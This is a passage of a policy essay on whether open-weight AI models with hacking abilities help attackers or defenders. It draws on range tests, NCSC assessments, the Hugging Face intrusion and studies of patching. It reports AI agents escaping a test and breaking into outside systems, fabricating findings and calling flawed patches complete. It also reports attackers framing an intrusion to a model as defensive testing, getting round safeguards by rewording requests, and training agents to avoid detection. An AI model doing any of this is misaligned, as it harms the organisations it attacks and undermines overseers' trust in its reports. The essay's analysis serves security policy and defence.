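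In September VulnCheck counted only two findings in the ledger marked as duplicates, and by November it counted 1,654, or 4.4% of the total. This increase may be a sign that searchers are beginning to find the same flaws. But it is so sudden that it may only reflect when someone checked for duplicates, and even at 4.4%, the great majority of findings have no match.

Depletion is also most likely in the software that people search most. Schneier on Security explains that models work best on code resembling their training data, such as popular browsers, web frameworks and the Linux kernel. They are probably worse at industrial control systems, medical device software and a regional bank's in-house programs. GLM-5.3 could therefore run out of flaws to find in Firefox and still find them in a hospital's equipment for years. In the two-searcher model, this less familiar software has a low p on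 both sides, which is where improvement helps attackers first. An attacker who knows the field could also supply the expertise the model lacks, while the software's maker may have nobody searching.

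## Adaptation, autonomy and speed

The third and fourth premises of the difference argument hold that a general model changes its behaviour when something blocks it, replaces skilled human labour, and works faster than defenders respond. Adaptation and speed matter because even many undiscovered flaws in a hospital's equipment are of little use to an attacker who gets stuck after the first one, or whom the staff catch within an hour.

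Phrases like "autonomous hacking" combine three distinct properties. *Adaptation* means changing course when a step fails. *Autonomy* means choosing the steps without a person directing each one. *Speed* is how long the steps take compared with the defenders' response. Earlier tools and attackers had some of these properties without the others.

| Attacker or tool | Changes course when blocked | Chooses steps without instructions | Speed |
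|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit launched from Metasploit | No | No | Seconds, for one step |
| The Morris worm of 1988 | Hardly | Yes, from a short fixed list | Thousands of machines within a day |
| A skilled intruder with ordinary tools | Yes | A person makes every decision | Days or weeks |
| An AI agent | Yes, with uneven success | Increasingly | Hours |

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) make a similar argument about security tools in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They say an AI agent is unpredictable in what it will do, what it will affect and who will be able to use it. None of these is new by itself, but they think the combination is, because limits in one respect used to make up for the lack of limits in another. A fuzzer may find almost anything, but its findings do no harm until somebody uses them. Metasploit gave exploits to many more people, but its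 users choose the target and work from a fixed collection.

They also point out that someone who writes an exploit can warn the software's maker before publishing it, while someone who builds a general hacking agent has no particular maker to warn. That removes a safeguard the precedent argument relies on, although AFL lacked it too, since Zalewski could not have warned everyone whose software it might crash.

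### Recognising a tool by what it repeats

A program that works the same way every time leaves the same traces. Security companies turn these traces into *signatures*, such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious file or a pattern in the way a scanner contacts machines. After one victim discovers the program, a company can send its signature to all customers, which protects even those who have not patched.

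A conventional tool gives much the same output each time, as Happe and colleagues note, but an agent's choices can differ between runs on the same target. An agent can also write new code for each victim, so a signature that detects one attack may not match the next.

Suppose an attacker goes after 100 organisations one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack by itself. As soon as one does, it gives the others a signature for detecting the attack. If the attacker uses a fixed tool and the signature always works, about 19 attacks succeed on average. If the attacks vary so much that the signature never works, 95 succeed. If the signature stops half of the later attacks, about 57 succeed. The numbers are invented to illustrate how variation takes away the protection that one victim's discovery gives everyone else.

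Criminals varied their code long before AI, using programs that scramble each copy of a malicious file. Defenders responded by watching what software does as well as what it looks like. Watching behavior is also the main reply to the third premise. An intruder who wants a company's research files has to identify the company's machines, get login details, reach the right machine and copy the files out. A model can write new code for each of these steps, but an account that suddenly signs in to forty machines at night looks suspicious whatever code is behind it.

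### Worms with fixed methods and worms with models

The first worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet did so without adapting its methods. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It had only a few ways of getting into a machine, including a list of common passwords. Programmers at several universities took copies apart and were circulating fixes within about a day. The fixes worked everywhere because every copy used the same methods.

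Morris had also misjudged how often the worm should install itself on a machine that already had it. Copies piled up and slowed the machines so much that administrators noticed almost at once. A human intruder would have seen the problem and held back, but the worm could not. WannaCry, almost thirty years later, could not adapt either, and a single kill switch stopped most of its spread.

Researchers have since shown that AI systems can help harmful material spread. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a message that AI email assistants copied into the emails they sent, passing it to other people's assistants. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes real attacks in which AI agents pick up malicious code from a poisoned software repository and carry it into other projects. In these cases the AI system carries harmful text or code that need not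 change as it travels, so a signature could still match it.

A worm that adapted to each machine would need access to a model wherever it went. The strongest open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary office computer, so the worm would have to consult a model running elsewhere, and defenders could look for that connection and block it. An attacker could instead have a model write a conventional worm, which would be fast and cheap to run but would have fixed methods. Smaller models may eventually remove this trade-off. Happe and colleagues cite research in which small models that people can run themselves achieved competitive results at testing networks.

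### Whether models are still noisy

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this observation could easily be out of date.

So far the NCSC has stood by it. On 24 November it described real attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a model to hacking tools and let it run an attack. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency still called this activity noisy, but warned that future frameworks might be designed for stealth. The frameworks search exhaustively and learn from failures immediately, which helps the attacker but presumably also produces much of the noise. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in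 AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post about much stronger models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency expected attacks by those models to be detectable too.

Test results also suggest that models can get much better at breaking into systems without getting better at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all of the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at all of the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On tasks that involved evading detection, it scored 52% and the older model 51%. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

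However, the NCSC learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, so its experience would look much the same if a few quiet attackers were getting through. The noise may also come partly from how people have set up the models. Rewarding a model only for reaching its goal, as most tests do, does not train it to be quiet. Further training or different instructions might make it quieter without any improvement in the underlying model.

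Noise also does nothing for an organisation with nobody watching its network, unless another victim's discovery reaches it as a signature.

### How much of an attack a model can run alone

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what Woodward and Rogoyski call the first publicly known case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale. Anthropic detected it in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and presented the work to the model as defensive testing. The attack targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting the stolen data, and that people stepped in at only a few decision points.

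The campaign succeeded in only a few break-ins. Its tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, so the novelty was in how the model coordinated them and in the number of targets. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated results, so the operators had to check its output.

If people still do a share *w* of the work in an attack, a team of a given size can run at most 1/*w* times as many operations as before. The limit is five times as many at 80% automation, ten at 90%, and a hundred at 99%. Checking false results adds to the human work, and if it took another 10% of the original effort, the limit at 90% automation would fall from ten times to five. The figure of 80 to 90% therefore describes a large gain for a skilled team, but the team was still needed. The figure also covers only the tactical work, and the group had to choose its targets and build the framework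 as well.

Models have needed less help since then. The NCSC reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. None had finished it. The models did worst at steps for which they had little training data and at managing several processes at once. The following month, Mythos Preview completed AISI's weakly defended network, The Last Ones.

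AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no further guidance.

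| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No route had been planted, so both successful models had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, is stronger evidence of adaptation than switching to the next item on a list.

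The result has several limits, most of which AISI states. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. Its software lacked patches from September onwards, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network had no cloud services or real users. It was also smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

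A setup error matters more than most of these. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. AISI says they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold, so the result is better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in from outside. AISI will test the two separately in the next version of the range. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It considers the results a minimum, since bigger budgets or better tools might improve them.

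Earlier in the year, Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that AI helped attackers exploit existing weaknesses more widely but did not yet let them break into organisations with sound basic security. Zero Energy makes that conclusion harder to defend, because its designers followed many standard practices and the models still reached their goal. But the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and GPT-6 Astra failed against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

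The 2025 campaign and AISI's test both support the claim that a general model can replace skilled labour, but they involved closed models, so neither measures what an open release adds. Open-weight models have performed less well in direct tests, though they are catching up. In a British and American government assessment in July, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was performing about as well as Mythos 5 on harder ranges. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test during 2027.

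Autonomy has a drawback for attackers too. A model given a goal and no firm limits may pursue it in ways its operator did not want, as OpenAI found when its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A spy who needs to stay inside one ministry's network for years may not want an agent that attacks a neighbouring company on its own initiative, while a criminal who will take money from anyone has less reason to object.

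### Which steps wait for people

Attackers and defenders both have some steps that a machine can do quickly and others that depend on people.

| | Machines can do quickly | People still hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Reading a published fix, building an exploit, searching a network, writing code for the next step | Choosing victims, checking doubtful results, waiting for somebody to open a page, negotiating a ransom |
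| Defence | Finding flaws, drafting patches, raising alerts, blocking known malicious files | Testing patches, agreeing on downtime, deciding whether to disconnect a system, replacing old equipment |

Attackers face their slow steps mostly before or after the break-in, while defenders face many of theirs during it, or between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its patch. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cited the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all of an attacker's problems are technical. Many of a defender's problems are not technical; for example, a hospital's security team may know exactly which machine to shut down but still need permission from the ward that uses it.

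Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. If an attacker's agent crashes a machine, the attacker can usually move on to another victim. If a defender's agent wrongly disconnects the payroll system, it causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of the defence, even though it slows the response. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* proposes using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate the response. Automating the response would remove the most delay, but Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on.

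Zero Energy had no defenders, but its times roughly indicate how quickly defenders would need to respond. If an attack began at six o'clock on a Friday evening, it would finish at about 9:25 on Saturday morning if it matched the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, and at lunchtime on Sunday if it matched the median GPT-6 Astra run. Staff who read alerts on Monday would be too late to stop either attack, but staff on duty all weekend would have many hours to act if it set off an alert. These times are only a rough guide because real networks are larger than AISI's range.

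Speed also matters before the break-in, when attackers try to use a flaw before people patch it. RAND's median time for human experts to build an exploit is 22 days. In the earlier patching illustration, with its half-life of 14 days, an exploit that took that long would work on about 40% of the machines exposed at first. One built in half a day, roughly the fastest time in the Firefox experiment, would work on 98%.

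After that the attacker gains little from more speed, because an exploit ready after one minute would reach only 2% more machines. Defenders can still gain a lot by patching faster. If half of the machines that eventually get the patch had it after one day instead of 14, an exploit ready after two days would work on 33% of machines instead of 92%. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies, but the median in Verizon's data was 43 days.

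Even quick patching may start too late. Open-source maintainers often share news of a flaw only privately until a fix is ready. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that keeping flaws secret temporarily appears incompatible with discovery this fast. One developer's experience doesn't show how often this works. But if a hint is usually enough, the normal disclosure routine gives defenders less of a head start than it used to, whether or not anyone publishes an exploit.

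### What it costs to run a model

Defenders of open release can reply, for all three properties, that a strong model needs expensive hardware, whereas a finished exploit runs on any laptop. Far more people can therefore download GLM-5.3 than can run it.

Nathan Lambert made this argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. He guessed that a model of that kind might have 8 trillion parameters and need on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to treat these figures as established. He concluded that such models would strengthen the best attackers without arming every teenager on the internet.

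Two months later, Saxe estimated that running GLM-5.2 would take eight H200s, a newer type of chip with more memory. At Lambert's implied price of $100 per chip per day, that is about $800 a day, or somewhat more because H200s cost more to rent. The two estimates are compatible because Lambert was guessing at the size of a closed model, while Saxe was describing a smaller one that people could already download.

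Most of the difference comes from memory. A model with P parameters of b bytes each needs at least P × b ÷ M chips, where M is the memory of one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 8 trillion parameters at one byte each need 100 chips, which matches Lambert's figure. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 35, or about $3,500 a day at the same price. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. Saxe expected compressed versions of GLM-5.2 to lower the cost this way.

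Attackers also don't need to own or rent the whole machine, because a hosting company can run the model and charge by use, as some did for Epoch's researchers. According to Martin, the NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to cheap open models and partly to people who illegally resell access to models. Saxe predicted a black market where buyers could use open-weight models without an account at a legitimate company. Lambert had also pointed out that a model needs good software around it to be effective, but by November the NCSC could name six frameworks that attackers might use.

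The hardware reply is therefore strongest for someone who has little money and wants to keep the whole operation private. It is weak for states, established criminal groups, and anyone willing to trust a hosting company or a reseller.

Computing costs still limit mass attacks. WannaCry could infect another computer at almost no cost to its creators, whereas an agent has to work through each network separately and uses computing power every time. At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 company networks would cost about $1.7 million. But one ransom payment of $50,000 would cover the computing for about 300 attempts.

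## What defenders gain from the same models

A company can spend the same $168 to attack its own network, then close whatever route the agent finds. This is the main reply to the claim that general models favour attackers. Defenders could use EternalBlue only to check whether a machine still had one flaw. A model that builds exploits can also write patches, read the records of a break-in and check new code before anyone installs it. Both sides benefit from its generality, provided that defenders can get the model and act on what it finds.

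### More defenders, more chips and control of the software

Saxe set out this reply on 1 July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. He thinks new AI abilities do not inherently favour either side, and that the outcome depends on who adopts them and how fast. He expects defenders to gain more because of their numbers, their computing power and their chance to check software before release. He also thinks they have the stronger motive, because they are losing and need the help, while a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation and so gains little from AI. But this leaves out unskilled attackers like the man in Addis Ababa, whom AI helped a great deal.

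Having more defenders helps most when one defender's work protects everyone. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But only the company that owns a network will check it for weak passwords, and attackers can pick whichever company has checked least. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that attackers with AI agents will go after niche and custom-built systems that used to take too much manual work. Such a system may have a single owner, who has to protect it without help from other defenders.

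Defenders' computing power is spread just as unevenly. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026), Caleb Withers argues in CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that defenders may be unable to afford the best models for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to probe part of it. The problem is greatest for companies with thousands of servers and millions of lines of code. For a small network, a weekly test attack at the median cost in AISI's experiment would cost about $8,700 a year in computing. Many small firms could afford that, but they would also need someone to fix what the tests found.

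Checking software before release is probably the best of the advantages Saxe describes for defenders, because attackers cannot search a program that nobody has published. Murphy and Stone also expect it to shift the balance towards defence in the long run. They considered the benefit small in 2025, because most of the code in use had already been written and models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Models may no longer be so much worse at reworking old code, but it still makes up most of the code in use.

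Makers of closed software have another advantage, since they can read their source code and attackers usually can't. In its April 2026 essay, Hugging Face argues that this advantage is shrinking and that open development is a better defence. It describes security as a race to find a flaw, confirm it, coordinate a response and distribute the patch. Many people can help at every stage in an open project, whereas only the vendor can see and fix the code of a closed product. But attackers can read open code too, as GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox experiment.

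Hugging Face also says open models give defenders abilities that only a few rich organisations would otherwise have. A hospital or bank could run such a model on its own machines, train it further on private data, and require a person to approve its riskier actions. Hugging Face advises against letting agents work with almost no human control.

Open weights have these advantages, but equal access does not by itself require open weights. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because their use is monitored. He therefore wants closed models with strong hacking abilities to be widely available, to give defenders an "unfair advantage". If he is right about attackers, releasing a closed model widely helps defence more than publishing its weights.

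His case for more American open-weight releases rests mainly on China. He fears that Chinese models will end up running commands on servers across democracies, and he thinks this far outweighs the extra help that American open weights would give attackers. This argument is about dependence on a rival state and does not show that open weights favour defenders. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he discussed why AI had so far favoured defenders, for example through mass bug-fixing and better network monitoring. He also discussed how governments would train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons.

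### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alerts detected the intrusion, and staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face staff first sent the attack records to leading closed models through commercial services. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, staff worked out the order of events, found which login details the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it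 sent no attack data or login details outside the company.

Several commentators saw the episode as evidence against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thinks that limits meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls attempts to control such models futile and wants defenders to have the best AI. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

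The case for open release is strong on access. A legitimate defender could not use closed models during an emergency, but an open-weight model worked. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations had access to the most capable American models, and that nobody drawing up a list of approved organisations can know who will be attacked next.

A closed developer can reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance. Anthropic had already started a programme that lets security professionals work without some of its safeguards (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). But vetting helps only people who have applied before they need it. Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready to run in-house before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

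The case is much weaker evidence on whether AI favours attack or defence because, by Hugging Face's account, GLM-5.2 analysed an intrusion that had already succeeded. The company still had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace the login details. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes, any day of the week. Brian Williamson, writing for CEPA, nonetheless concludes that AI defence matches AI offence as long as safeguards don't get in the way, and says that the Chinese model succeeded in "defusing the danger".

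The intruders were closed models running with reduced safeguards, so the incident does not show how much attackers gain from an open release. The models were looking for the answers to a test, and a criminal might have done more damage. The incident also does not show that defenders need open-weight models as capable as GLM-5.3, since the older GLM-5.2 was good enough for this analysis.

Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, with its own hardware and staff who work on AI every day. Even so, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. An accounting firm in the same position would probably have had no model of its own.

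### Can models repair what they can attack?

Equal access helps defenders less if a model is better at breaking software than at fixing it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested both abilities on the same flaws. They used five software environments with no public solutions. Four contained flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a variant they had built.

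Agents had to submit an exploit when attacking and, when defending, a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Fixed grading programs scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32). Attack scored higher in the other three, and in two of those no repair earned any credit.

The results also differed greatly between models.

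| Model | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's cyber-access model | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

GLM-5.3 had the best repair score, so a defender who used it here lost no repair performance by choosing an open-weight model. But its attack score was nearly twice its repair score. The two scores use different criteria, so this doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 is twice as good at attacking as at repairing. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, and five environments are too few to represent software in general.

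A larger comparison used 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 of them and repaired 175. GPT-5.5, a newer model running in the same software, exploited 201 and repaired 178, a gain of 40 exploits but only three repairs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that a model can improve at attack without improving much at defence. In two further environments, which tested weaknesses in encryption, repair scores were higher than attack scores.

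A patch can also pass its first test and still leave the software open to attack. In the five nonpublic environments, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%) after the first had stopped working. Each interval was a stretch of testing during which the software did not change. Some intervals covered unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches.

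In a related experiment, the defending agent patched the code, and an attacking agent could then read the patch. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to build or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 patches the attacker got around.

In the nonpublic environments, 9 of the 12 patches that agents reported as complete repairs earned less than full marks. Telling agents where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments. Programmers who know their own software can often give such hints and test the result. The study measured agents working alone, so it probably understates what a good programmer can do with the same model.

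### More valid reports than people can handle

Programmers' time is the scarcest resource in many open-source projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, used to receive AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for bug reports. Within a few months, useful reports had mostly replaced the false ones, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

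The better reports take longer to deal with. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each one takes hours or days to assess, though a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix. He thinks models are great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug endangers anyone. He also receives the same findings from different people running the same tools. He quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan.

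Other projects have the same problem. The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. An attacker with the same findings has far less to do, because he can stop at the first flaw that works, while Stenberg has to assess every report and make sure that each fix doesn't break curl for its users.

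As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, according to a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws roughly tripled, to about 4,460.

The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Anthropic has also since removed many duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the totals for the two dates are not exactly comparable. VulnCheck's much lower figure of 0.6% fixed is a share of all suspected flaws, including more than 30,000 that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step on its side too.

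Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design patches. Companies can patch their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

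Better filtering would help volunteer maintainers. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Maintainers can also release fixes faster when they have to. After a report of one serious flaw, curl brought its October release forward by a few weeks and included 21 other security fixes (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

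### Waiting for somebody else's fix

Even when maintainers fix a flaw quickly, they can't update every product that contains their code. Murphy and Stone give the example of Heartbleed, which had a simple fix that users of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But makers of industrial controllers and firewall management products had built the faulty code into their products, so each had to prepare and test its own update. These updates took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business never received one.

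Hugging Face warns that much old device software is closed and no longer maintained. Defenders can use AI models to find its flaws, but an owner who can't change the software has to replace the device or cut it off from the network. A better model may help attackers exploit such equipment immediately, but only give the owner a stronger reason to replace it.

Murphy and Stone's main concern is what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses used a second login step and 19% had trained staff in security during the previous year. Murphy and Stone argue that writing fixes isn't the slow step for most systems, because many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. A model that writes patches faster is little help to an organisation that takes two months to install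 them.

Large companies can be late to patch too. In March 2017 the American credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff patched within days but missed one old application. In May, intruders broke in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems.

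AI could probably have found the forgotten application, because it can keep an inventory by reading system logs and network traffic. Murphy and Stone expect that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders as well. But each company has to connect such tools to its own mix of systems, which takes time and money. Equifax had a security staff and a list of what to fix, and still didn't finish the work. Companies that wait for an attack before investing may also find too few specialists to hire, particularly if many others were attacked at the same time.

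Saxe wants defenders to use AI for this neglected work, which includes dealing with administration pages open to the internet, logins without two-factor authentication, outdated software and accounts with too many permissions. Existing defences are enough for all of these problems, and an organisation that fixed them would be harder to attack, whichever model the attacker used. It would still depend on its suppliers for patches, but it would no longer take months to install them.

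Defenders gain most from AI models when they write their own software and employ people to fix it. Many of these defenders, such as Mozilla, already have access to the strongest closed models, so open weights add relatively little except the ability to search for flaws with the same model attackers use. A small hospital would struggle to run GLM-5.3 and gains mainly when its suppliers patch faster and it installs the updates. Open weights matter most to defenders who have the skill and hardware to run a model but aren't approved to use the strongest closed models or can't send their data to another company. Hugging Face was in that position in July. Nobody has measured how many other defenders are, or how much they gain from an open release compared with attackers.

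## Releases that cannot be undone and the value of delay

Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 in July because nobody, including Z.ai, could deny it access. Attackers have the same access and will keep it. The fifth premise of the difference argument is that a model's release cannot be undone, but an exploit's release cannot be undone either. The two differ in what people can do when a release turns out badly.

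### Remedies after a release

One patch protected any machine that installed it from every copy of EternalBlue, but no patch offers the same protection against a general-purpose model, so its developer has to respond by restricting how people use it. The developer of a closed model can close accounts, tighten safeguards, or withdraw the model altogether, and a government can force it to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and the more heavily safeguarded Fable, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of Mythos.

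These remedies stop working once the weights are public. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. The model page lists 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions. Users can also remove the safeguards, though many don't need to. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed.

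Z.ai could publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but an attacker would have no reason to replace a model that follows their instructions with one that refuses. Software patches are different because people install them to protect themselves.

Removable safeguards may still do some good. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that they can deter casual misusers even though a skilled attacker will remove them, and that developers should weigh this against the trouble they cause legitimate users. The deterrent is presumably weaker when stripped versions are easy to find online. But the safeguards on closed models are not fully reliable either, as the man in Addis Ababa showed by rewording his requests.

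The fifth premise mostly depends on the second, but irreversibility also affects when to release. Because a developer can delay a release but can't undo one, it may gain by testing the model first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open release has an 80% chance of doing 1 unit of net good a month and a 20% chance of doing 3 units of net harm. A rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, after which this release makes no difference. Releasing now is worth 6 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) = 1.2 units on average. If two months of testing is enough to tell which case holds, the developer could test first and release the model only if it does net good, which is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 units on average. Testing for five months would be worth only 0.8 units, less than releasing immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it well before the rival's release.

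### Why capabilities spread

Opponents of restriction reply that somebody will always publish a model with equivalent capabilities, so withholding one only delays public access to those capabilities. For hacking, the delay is currently about four to seven months.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the most anyone can expect is some delay. The performance a developer gets for a given budget depends on how much computation the money buys and how much performance training gets from that computation. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

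Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this improvement. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model than before. The richest developers therefore tend to stay ahead even as others reach their earlier level. They will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and they can use it for defence before weaker models acquire it.

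Publishing the weights of a strong model bypasses the access effect, because users no longer have to pay for training. How soon an ability spreads then depends on when someone who can afford to train such a model releases its weights.

A lead also loses some of its value if performance approaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one hardly matters. Something similar could happen with hacking. If GLM-5.3 can already get into a hospital's network, a closed model that is twice as good protects the hospital only if somebody uses it to find and fix the weakness.

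### Adaptation buffers

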